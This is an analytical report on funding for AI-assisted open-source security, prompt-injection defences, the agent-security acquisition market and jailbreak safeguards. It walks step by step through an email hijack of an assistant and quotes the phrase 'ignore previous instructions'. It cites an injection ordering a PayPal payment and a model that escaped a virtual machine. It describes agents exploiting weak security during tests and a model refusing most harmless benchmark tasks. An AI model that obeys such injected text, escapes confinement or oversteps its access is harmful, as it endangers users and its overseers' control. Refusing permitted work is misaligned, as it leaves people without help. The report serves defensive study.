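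Anthropic attributed the contrast with Claude Security's 2,100 repairs largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The two counts are not directly comparable, because many of the open-source reports were recent, the industry normally allows 90 days for a fix, and the 2,100 repairs were not limited to serious flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check its data.

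Several programmes have since paid experts to do more of the maintainers' work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) announced a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers check every finding before a maintainer sees it and help write the patch. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft ran an AI system on six projects. The system flagged 9,791 possible problems, according to Volný's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, a Czech news article. After removing duplicates and having specialists check the rest, the companies sent maintainers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. The table compares the results, including a running count from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

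| Programme | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed | Share fixed | Who prepared the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scan, by 22 May 2026 | 530 (serious only) | 75 | 14% | Usually the maintainers |
| Patch the Planet, running count | 2,055 | 472 | 23% | Trail of Bits engineers, with the maintainers |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, by 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 | 56% | GitHub and Microsoft proposed one with each report |

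The programmes covered different projects and gave maintainers different amounts of time, so the table cannot prove that supplying fixes raised the share, but it is consistent with the maintainers' own accounts. The curl project, whose software transfers data in a vast number of applications, stopped accepting security reports for part of the summer so that its exhausted maintainers could rest, and reopened on 3 August.

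### Who pays for the shared repairs

Companies have given some money for this work without getting a product in return. Anthropic agreed to give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*). In March, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects (Linux Foundation, 2026). Anthropic donated $4 million under Project Glasswing, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

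Much of the larger support comes as credits, which pay for a model to scan code or draft a patch. Anthropic's fund for open-source security, announced in August, offers $35 million in credits, and OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support. Anthropic says the limit is now the human capacity to check, report and repair flaws, so credits may help maintainers less than the same amount in wages.

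Nineteen organisations, including banks, cloud companies and AI developers, went further in June by joining Akrites, a shared response team that coordinates repairs to critical open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) said that founding members would contribute engineers and funding, but did not publish a total. Less than two weeks earlier, the security firm Chainguard had announced its own coalition, Athena, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*.

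Some maintainers distrusted the offer. In the Openwall mailing-list discussion *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026), Eli Schwartz repeated a report that Akrites would take over publishing fixes for projects that responded too slowly. David Wheeler pointed him to the announcement, which promises that Akrites will do this only for critical packages with no active maintainer and will work on maintainers' terms elsewhere. The promise matters because a company's deadline may suit its own products better than the project's other users.

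A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Kumari cites one study in which companies took 55 days on average to fix serious flaws in their applications, and another in which half the flaws in third-party components were still unfixed after 358 days. Hospitals and water companies have particular trouble because they run old systems that they cannot easily stop for an update. Anthropic plans to give more defenders of critical infrastructure access to its strongest models if they meet strict security requirements. A small utility may not have the staff to meet those requirements, and would then depend on whatever its suppliers sell.

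### ARIA's bet on proofs

ARIA's call of 20 May 2026 offers £20 million for software whose most important security properties are mathematically proven, to reduce the number of patches needed. Three to six blue teams will receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build the software, and an independent red team will receive £2 million to £3 million to attack it. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The programme ends in November 2027.

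A test runs a program on selected inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A proof shows, by reasoning about the program, that a stated property holds for every input, such as never reading another user's memory. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

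Verification has been difficult because it takes so much work. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. ARIA hopes AI can do most of this work. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications (exact statements of what a program must do). Ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language but only 27% in another.

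A proof shows only that software meets its specification. One of ARIA's suggested targets is the software that decides which devices may join a private network. A team could prove that this software admits only authorised devices, but if an administrator authorised a thief's laptop by mistake, the thief would get in even though the proof was correct. ARIA's argument also leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems and attacks through suppliers. ARIA estimates that the attacks its argument does cover account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

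ARIA puts the "global public-good value" of a robust defence against those attacks at a trillion pounds a year or more. That figure is for solving the whole problem, which a few verified components would not do. ARIA's stated reasons are that finding and patching flaws one by one favours attackers and that proofs have been too slow and expensive for general use, not that companies would refuse to pay. Ammann adds that defenders have to install each patch in systems they cannot easily interrupt, and that attackers use the delay.

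ARIA prefers components that protect many other systems. The owners of those systems can benefit without paying, which would be another reason for public funding. Private investors are also interested in proofs, as the startup Theorem's commercial backing shows. ARIA lets teams own the software they build but requires them to publish their specifications and proofs, which a company might otherwise keep to itself.

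### Whether this is AI security at all

A funder concerned with catastrophic risks from AI could accept all of this and still decline to fund the work. Volunteers lacked money before language models existed, and a safer time-zone file protects society in general without making any AI system safer. Chaver's view that critical infrastructure already has resources also supports declining.

ARIA moved in the opposite direction, towards cybersecurity. Its programme originally aimed to create AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the agency cancelled a part that would have given £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning research, and that it turned to cybersecurity in response to the rapid advance of AI. But ARIA is a public agency with a broad purpose, so its choice does not show that a specialist funder should do the same.

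The better argument against declining to fund this work is that AI safety depends partly on the security of the software that AI systems run on. ARIA's targets include the programs that serve AI models to users, where a flaw could let an attacker steal or alter model weights. Trail of Bits asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine, a type of software enclosure that developers use to confine AI agents. The model escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. Such flaws are ordinary, but they create an AI safety problem for a developer that relies on the enclosure to contain an untrustworthy model.

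This argument applies to only some open-source software. It justifies a grant to verify a virtual machine or the system that guards a model's weights, but gives a specialist funder little reason to pay for an image library. For most other projects, the shortage of maintainers is a problem for governments and the companies that use the code to address.

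## Prompt injection and the market for agent security

A programmer can test a fix for an ordinary software flaw by repeating the attack, but a prompt injection that has been blocked may still succeed when reworded. Security companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for startups that promise to protect AI agents, but researchers have shown that many well-known defences fail against a determined attacker.

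### How a hostile email takes over an assistant

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a possible attack on an assistant that can read and send email. Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, which organises competitions in attacking AI models. In his example, a user asks the assistant to read the day's messages and forward anything about operations to her chief of staff.

1. The assistant's software assembles one long text for the model, containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails.
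2. One email comes from an attacker. It includes a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's messages to an outside address.
3. The model reads the whole text and works out what to do next. If it treats the attacker's sentence as part of its task, it produces a command to forward the messages.
4. The software carries out the command with the user's own permissions, so to the mail server it looks like any other request from her account.
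5. The assistant finishes the original task too. The chief of staff gets the right emails and nobody notices anything wrong.

The attacker needed only the user's email address and an assistant that could both read messages from strangers and send mail.

The model is vulnerable because the request and the emails reach it as a single text. Software converts that text into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word or a character. As SignalFire's *We need startups to fight prompt injection, the top LLM security risk* (2024) explains, the tokens carry no record of who wrote them. The word "forward" becomes the same number whether the user or the attacker typed it. A programmer can avoid SQL injection by sending the database its command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising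 new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to keep a language model from treating data as commands.

Developers can put labels around the emails and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This helps, but the model learned to respect the labels only from examples, so an attacker can look for wording that the examples did not prepare it for. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that defences which depend on learned behaviour generally give no firm guarantee.

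Users also want their assistants to act on what they read. If a supplier writes "please send me the signed contract", the user may want the assistant to send it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, found that agents became easier to hijack as users left more decisions to them. In simulated banking tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and no added defence, the attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user had left the most decisions to the agent. People buy agents to delegate work to them, so the most useful agents are also the most exposed to these attacks.

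### From investment theses to acquisitions

Investors saw a business opportunity in this problem before most companies had agents to protect. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the venture capital firm Greylock published a list of openings for security startups that included prompt injection, AI agent identity and model monitoring. Greylock had not yet invested in the market and thought attacks on models were still mostly theoretical. It expected AI security to develop like cloud security, where many of the largest companies started years after customers began moving to the cloud.

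In February 2024, SignalFire, another investor, ranked prompt injection as the greatest new risk. Some startups were already selling guardrails as "LLM firewalls". SignalFire pointed out that a firewall that uses a language model to recognise injections is itself vulnerable to them. It also wondered whether model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would solve the problem, because it was limiting their growth. SignalFire still invited founders with new approaches to get in touch.

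Startups raised larger sums over the next two years. Dreadnode, which tests AI systems by attacking them, raised $14 million in early 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Fiddler AI, which monitors agents, raised $30 million in January 2026, bringing its total funding to $100 million. In August, Obsidian Security raised $85 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, according to CNA's *Obsidian Security raises funding at $1.1 billion valuation on AI security demand*. Greylock, already an investor, took part.

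By then, larger companies were buying the startups. Their products fall into four groups.

In **automated testing**, a program sends many known attacks to a model or agent and reports which ones worked. Dreadnode's product uses more than 100 attack strategies and ranks the flaws it finds by severity. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a company with a similar product, and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies running AI "coworkers".

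**Guardrails.** F5, which sells products for managing network traffic, agreed in December to buy Zenity. The companies plan to block malicious instructions by combining F5's control over traffic with Zenity's information about what an agent is doing, according to *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026).

**Monitoring.** Fiddler records an agent's reasoning and tool use, and flags changes in its behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode in November. CrowdStrike says that another of its products, Guardian, protects agents from attack, while Fiddler checks that they "behaved as intended" (RTTNews, *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust*, 2026). CrowdStrike also added a switch to Guardian that lets administrators stop an agent and cut its network access.

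Identity and permissions products give each agent its own account, a responsible owner and a list of the data it may reach. SailPoint bought Entro, which works in this area, in June (Deutscher, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*, 2026). *Palo Alto Eyes $500 Million Purchase of Clutch Security* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks was in talks in November to buy Clutch Security, whose software tracks the passwords and codes that agents use. The article also lists purchases by Okta and Workday.

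| Buyer and startup | Main product | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| SailPoint, Entro | Identity and permissions | $200 million |
| CrowdStrike, Fiddler AI | Monitoring | About $400 million |
| CrowdStrike, Dreadnode | Automated testing | About $95 million |
| F5, Zenity | Blocking malicious instructions | About $700 million |
| Palo Alto Networks, Clutch Security (talks only) | Identity and permissions | About $500 million |

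The four agreed deals in the table total about $1.4 billion. CrowdStrike did not disclose what it paid, so the prices of its two deals come from press reports. The money goes to the startups' shareholders and reflects what the buyers expect to earn, so it does not measure what customers have spent on protection. Obsidian said its new funding should last until it has positive cash flow, which means its customers were not yet covering its costs.

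The deals also don't show how much companies will pay to stop prompt injection in particular. PYMNTS links the acquisitions partly to incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and CNA's report on Obsidian describes two such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In both, the agents exploited weak security during tests without instructions from an attacker. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage whether or not an attacker is involved. The Paypers' *Cyera to acquire Oasis Security for AI Agents* reports that Cyera, a data security company, made this argument when it agreed to buy the identity firm Oasis Security. An agent with valid credentials and a goal can expose sensitive data without an attacker's help.

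The two companies also claimed that the number of "non-human identities" (accounts used by software, including agents) in Fortune 500 companies had grown by nearly 500% in six months. Both companies sell products for managing such accounts, so the figure needs independent confirmation before anyone uses it to estimate market size.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Most published tests of these defences replayed fixed lists of attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations instead used adaptive attacks to test 12 well-known defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

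The table gives their results for several defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Check text with a separate filter | Over 90% |
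| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time without the user's request and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

Fixed attacks had made these defenses look much stronger, succeeding as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought prompt injection was almost solved.

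The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. The best automated method succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The attacks still got past every filter the researchers tried, even when they combined filters.

These percentages measure whether a defence can fail, and they overstate how often it would fail in ordinary use. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. When they attacked the filters, their program could also see each filter's confidence that it had found an attack. A criminal who emails a company may get no feedback. However, the people in the competition also had limited information about the defences and still got through, so a company should not rely on secrecy.

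A stricter filter catches more injections but also flags more harmless messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's assistants read a million emails a day and ten of them contain an injection. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day to catch at most ten attacks. If the company loosens the filter to spare its staff, more attacks get through. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked so much like ordinary business messages that the filters could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless ones.

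*AutoDojo* measured this tradeoff for PIGuard on a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it. But the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a drop of more than a third. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time even with the filter, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

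### What developers do inside their own models

Newer models resist the old attacks much better than earlier models did. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 tasks containing fixed injections on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warned against concluding that GPT-5.5 was immune. In a large study they cite, adaptive attacks had some success against every leading model tested.

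But Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same simulated environment. The environment came from a well-known prompt injection benchmark, and the researchers suspected that the model associated it with attacks, so the refusals may be rarer in real use.

Google combines training with other defences in Gemini for Workspace, its business suite of email and documents. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that nobody can "solve" prompt injection and move on. Google's staff and automated programs look for new attacks, and the company pays outsiders who report them. It generates variants of each attack and uses them to retrain its filters and make Gemini more resistant. Some defences are ordinary rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action or limiting which tools an agent may use one after another.

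Google tests each new defence by attacking products such as Gmail with and without it. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but does not give a rate. Most of the test attacks are variants of ones already in Google's catalogue, so the comparison may be a poor measure of how well a defence stops new kinds of attack. Customers have to take the improvement on trust, although Google has a strong interest in making the defences work because it sells the assistant as well as the protection.

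### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Another approach is to assume that an attacker may fool a model and to restrict what the model can then do. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never reads emails, which go to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the user wants a summary, the quarantined model writes it and the privileged model receives only a label such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then tell the software to display summary 1 without reading the text.

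Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder. Only the quarantined model may read the email, so it has to extract the address. An instruction hidden in the email could make it return an attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the reminder there.

The researchers closed this gap with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model first writes a short program, based only on the user's request, to fetch the latest email, extract an address and send a reminder to it. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before sending the reminder, it applies a rule that reminders may go only to addresses the user trusts, and asks her to approve any other. The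 hidden instruction can still change the address, but it cannot add a step to the program. It also cannot override the rule, however it is worded, because ordinary code does the checking.

CaMeL has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to write and update the rules. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start agreeing to everything. An attacker can also influence any decision already in the program. For example, if the user says "book the Grand, or the Plaza if the Grand is full", a false notice that the Grand is full will send her to the Plaza. Because the program is written before the agent reads anything, CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads, and that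 33 of the 41 needed extra computing.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces usefulness on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent hands out work to four specialised ones. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, perhaps because they are better at planning a task before seeing the data. The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. Their setup therefore protected only the agent's plan. The attack on Bob's address would still have worked, and adding rules to stop it might have reduced usefulness further.

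The same researchers found that CaMeL's guarantee fails when agents work together. In one test, a user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's design correctly.

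The modified version of CaMeL passes untrusted data between agents through a separate channel. In simulated tasks across the five models, fixed attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and never with the modified version. The modification reduced usefulness by another 3.2 points on average. The result supports the multi-agent funders' decision to fund research on attacks that spread between agents but not on attacks against a single agent, because protecting each agent separately did not fully protect the group.

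A buyer comparing these numbers might still reject CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all the fixed attacks without it, so the buyer would see a less useful agent and no improvement in security. CaMeL's advantage should appear against adaptive attacks, which few buyers can run, so the used-car problem applies here too.

### Whether guardrails mislead their buyers

Schulhoff argues that much of the industry sells a test that always finds problems together with a remedy that doesn't work. In his account of a typical sale, which he admits is somewhat speculative, a vendor runs automated attacks on a company's chatbot and shows the head of security that the chatbot can produce hate speech or bad advice. The vendor then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack. But every current language model fails some of these tests, so the demonstration would have alarmed any customer. The guardrail's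 high score comes from a fixed list of attacks written to fool other systems.

Even a genuine score of 99% would give limited protection. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 500 attempts, the probability of at least one success would be over 99%. An adaptive attacker should need fewer attempts, since each failure may suggest what to change. Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security for the same reason.

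Schulhoff also thinks most companies have little to fear from these attacks. A chatbot without access to tools or private data lets users do little harm that they couldn't already do with a public model. A company can isolate an agent that runs code and limit which data any system may read. He sees the real danger in agents that read material from strangers and can also act on a user's behalf. For these he recommends ordinary access restrictions and staff who understand both AI and security. He considers monitoring and governance products useful. About $600 million of the $1.4 billion in the table of deals went to monitoring and identity products, which he largely does not criticize.

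Schulhoff has a business interest in this advice. At the end of the essay, he advertises HackAPrompt's private testing by human experts and the courses he teaches in attacking AI systems. He would benefit if companies stopped buying automated products and hired or trained people instead. He also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the study is not independent support for his essay. But his co-authors included Google DeepMind employees who reported that Google's own filter had failed, which did not help Google's sales.

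In the essay, Schulhoff described CaMeL as a system that gives an agent only the permissions its task requires, and argued that it fails when a task requires both reading and sending email. On 10 February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised the original version of CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it. The correction does not affect his evidence about guardrails, but it weakens his claim that research on defences has no strong direction, because CaMeL was the best candidate for one.

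Vendors reply that guardrails are only one layer of protection. Blue41, which sells monitoring for agents, accepts that protection is weaker for agents than for traditional software. It recommends guardrails to catch familiar attacks and make others harder to carry out, along with limits built into the system and monitoring of what agents do. The vendors and their critic agree that guardrails alone are not enough, and Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warns that relying only on them creates "a false sense of security".

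People disagree about whether the extra effort of getting past guardrails deters attackers. Schulhoff reports that people in his competitions kept going until they succeeded, even if it took a bit longer. But they were there to defeat guardrails, whereas a criminal with thousands of possible victims can move on to an easier one. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value because they block unsophisticated attacks.

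### Attacks on the open web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for injections aimed at AI systems. It looked for familiar phrases, used Gemini to judge the intention behind them, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, or attempts to make assistants recommend the site's owner over competitors. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments. Google found little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had already published.

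The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the totals, so the starting number could have been very small.

The security company Forcepoint found more determined attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that gave agents full instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another told coding assistants to delete files. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). But Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggested some attackers were using shared tools.

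Both searches probably understate the threat. They relied partly on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they were most likely to find the crude attacks that a guardrail would also catch. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and an injection sent by email would not appear on a public website.

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported that criminals had set up a website offering a fake software library, with hidden instructions telling AI agents to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four of the 26 models Zscaler tested in a closed environment paid. The fee was only a few dollars, perhaps to stay below the spending limits that users set for their agents. The criminals' account had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there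 was no evidence that an agent had paid outside the test. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

So far, this evidence fits the vendors' argument better than Schulhoff's. The known attackers are mostly opportunists, and a filter that stops familiar wording would stop many of them. That advantage may not last. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to automate their work.

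### Who did the research

AI developers and universities employed most of the researchers behind the better defences and tests. CaMeL came from Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* had authors from ETH Zurich and Northeastern University as well as the three large AI developers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes other ways of restricting agents, and its 11 authors came from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs (Willison, 2025).

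Security companies played a smaller part. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote CaMeL, had moved to the AI Sequrity Company by the time he worked on *The Attacker Moves Second* and on the study of CaMeL in groups of agents. He may therefore have an interest in the design's success, although the second study reports one of its failures. That study also involved the University of Oxford and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so the AI safety field contributed to this work even though some of its funders gave prompt injection low priority.

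Authors' affiliations don't show exactly who paid for the research, since a university researcher may have a government or philanthropic grant, but they suggest that AI developers paid for a large share of it. Developers want to sell agents that can handle email and payments, and prompt injection makes customers reluctant to give agents that access. A funder who expected companies to support this research would have been largely right, although much of the support came from the companies that build models, while the security startups attracted the acquisitions.

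Companies have less reason to fund independent tests of commercial products than to develop the products themselves. A vendor gains little by publishing an adaptive test that its own guardrail fails, and a customer who pays for such a test also benefits every other customer, who pays nothing. A grant for public tests could therefore add more than a grant for another filter.

### How much of the problem companies have covered

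Investors and security companies have clearly put money into protecting agents. How much customers have paid to stop prompt injection is less certain, because the products that address it also deal with careless agents and stolen passwords.

The defenses companies bought are partly effective. Filters stop familiar attacks, and restrictions on an agent's permissions limit the damage from new ones. However, no filter tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* withstood an adaptive attacker. CaMeL gives a much stronger guarantee for a single agent, but it makes the product less capable.

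The market has done least for the version of the problem that could cause a catastrophe. An AI developer's coding agent might read a hostile web page while it has access to model weights or to the systems that monitor other models. The attacker could be a state with money, patience and skilled staff, much closer to the attacker that Nasr and colleagues assumed than to a website operator seeking a few dollars. The developer could defend itself by keeping the agent off the open web or away from anything sensitive, but that would slow its research, and much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on others.

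## Jailbreaks and red-teaming

In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, the user is the attacker. The harm may fall on the company that runs the chatbot or on people with no connection to it.

A bank has its own reason to buy a guardrail that stops customers from getting its chatbot to swear or promise a loan. But when a model helps someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on third parties. The bank's guardrail does not protect them, because the attacker can use the same model through another service. The model's developer has to provide that protection, and it would pay the full cost while third parties received much of the benefit.

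### What a dangerous user needs from a model

A novice who wants to build a weapon needs many good answers from a model, whereas a single bad answer can embarrass a bank. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the novice needs reliably accurate information, because he cannot check it himself, and detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of his questions. A universal jailbreak gets such answers across a whole subject, which in effect turns a guarded model into an unguarded one.

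Suppose a project has ten steps that a novice cannot do alone, and a jailbreak has an independent 70% chance of producing a correct answer for each. His chance of getting all ten right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. He can ask again but cannot tell which answers were wrong. A trained chemist who needs help with only one step has a 70% chance of success with the same jailbreak. An imperfect safeguard can therefore stop most novices and still do little against an expert.

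Cyberattacks are harder to prevent this way because one working attack may be enough, and the attacker can run the code to see whether it works. People who defend software also ask many of the same questions as attackers.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 safeguard started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. The list allowed the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help purify restricted chemicals. An AI model wrote example questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and the researchers translated and paraphrased them to add variety. They then trained two classifiers, models that sort text into categories, on these examples. One checked the user's message. The other scored the answer as the main model wrote it and cut it off if the score passed a threshold. Anthropic could cover a new danger by changing the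 list and generating new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success exposed a bug in the surrounding software that let the answer continue briefly after a classifier had flagged it.

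The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The long human test was run on the prototype, not on the version with the tolerable refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that a participant in a bounty programme had found a universal jailbreak.

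*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Some attacks had worked because the question and the answer each looked harmless alone, so a single classifier now reads them together. This increased the safeguard's computation by about 50%. To reduce it, the researchers added a lighter first check called a probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter model.

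The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those conversations,

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch attacks that one of them would miss.

The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design with a lower refusal rate.

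| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Out of a million ordinary requests, it would refuse about 500, some of which may be correct refusals, compared with about 3,800 that the practical version from 2025 would have wrongly refused.

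The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker. If it were no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the version with two classifiers to answer all eight questions in such detail, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, roughly one person's working year, and a state could easily spend more.

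Anthropic's staff did nearly all of this research, and Anthropic paid the bounties. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the system. Sharma and colleagues describe their work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They also wanted safeguards that would allow wide deployment of models with advanced scientific skills. Anthropic therefore had a commercial motive too, because a good filter lets a developer sell a model it might otherwise have to withhold. Philanthropists could have funded research to make such filters cheaper, but in this case Anthropic did.

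### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by having its experts pose as attackers and timing how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts found one in every system they tested.

AISI compared how long an expert needed to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, into helping with biological misuse. The first took ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

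This comparison covers two systems and doesn't establish an industry-wide trend. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. The test measured whether the model complied with a request, not whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the same model with other types of request. Developers may build an extra monitor for biology alone, and it's easier to block requests that few people make for legitimate reasons. Some researchers need advice on growing a dangerous virus, but blocking all advice on software flaws would inconvenience every security team.

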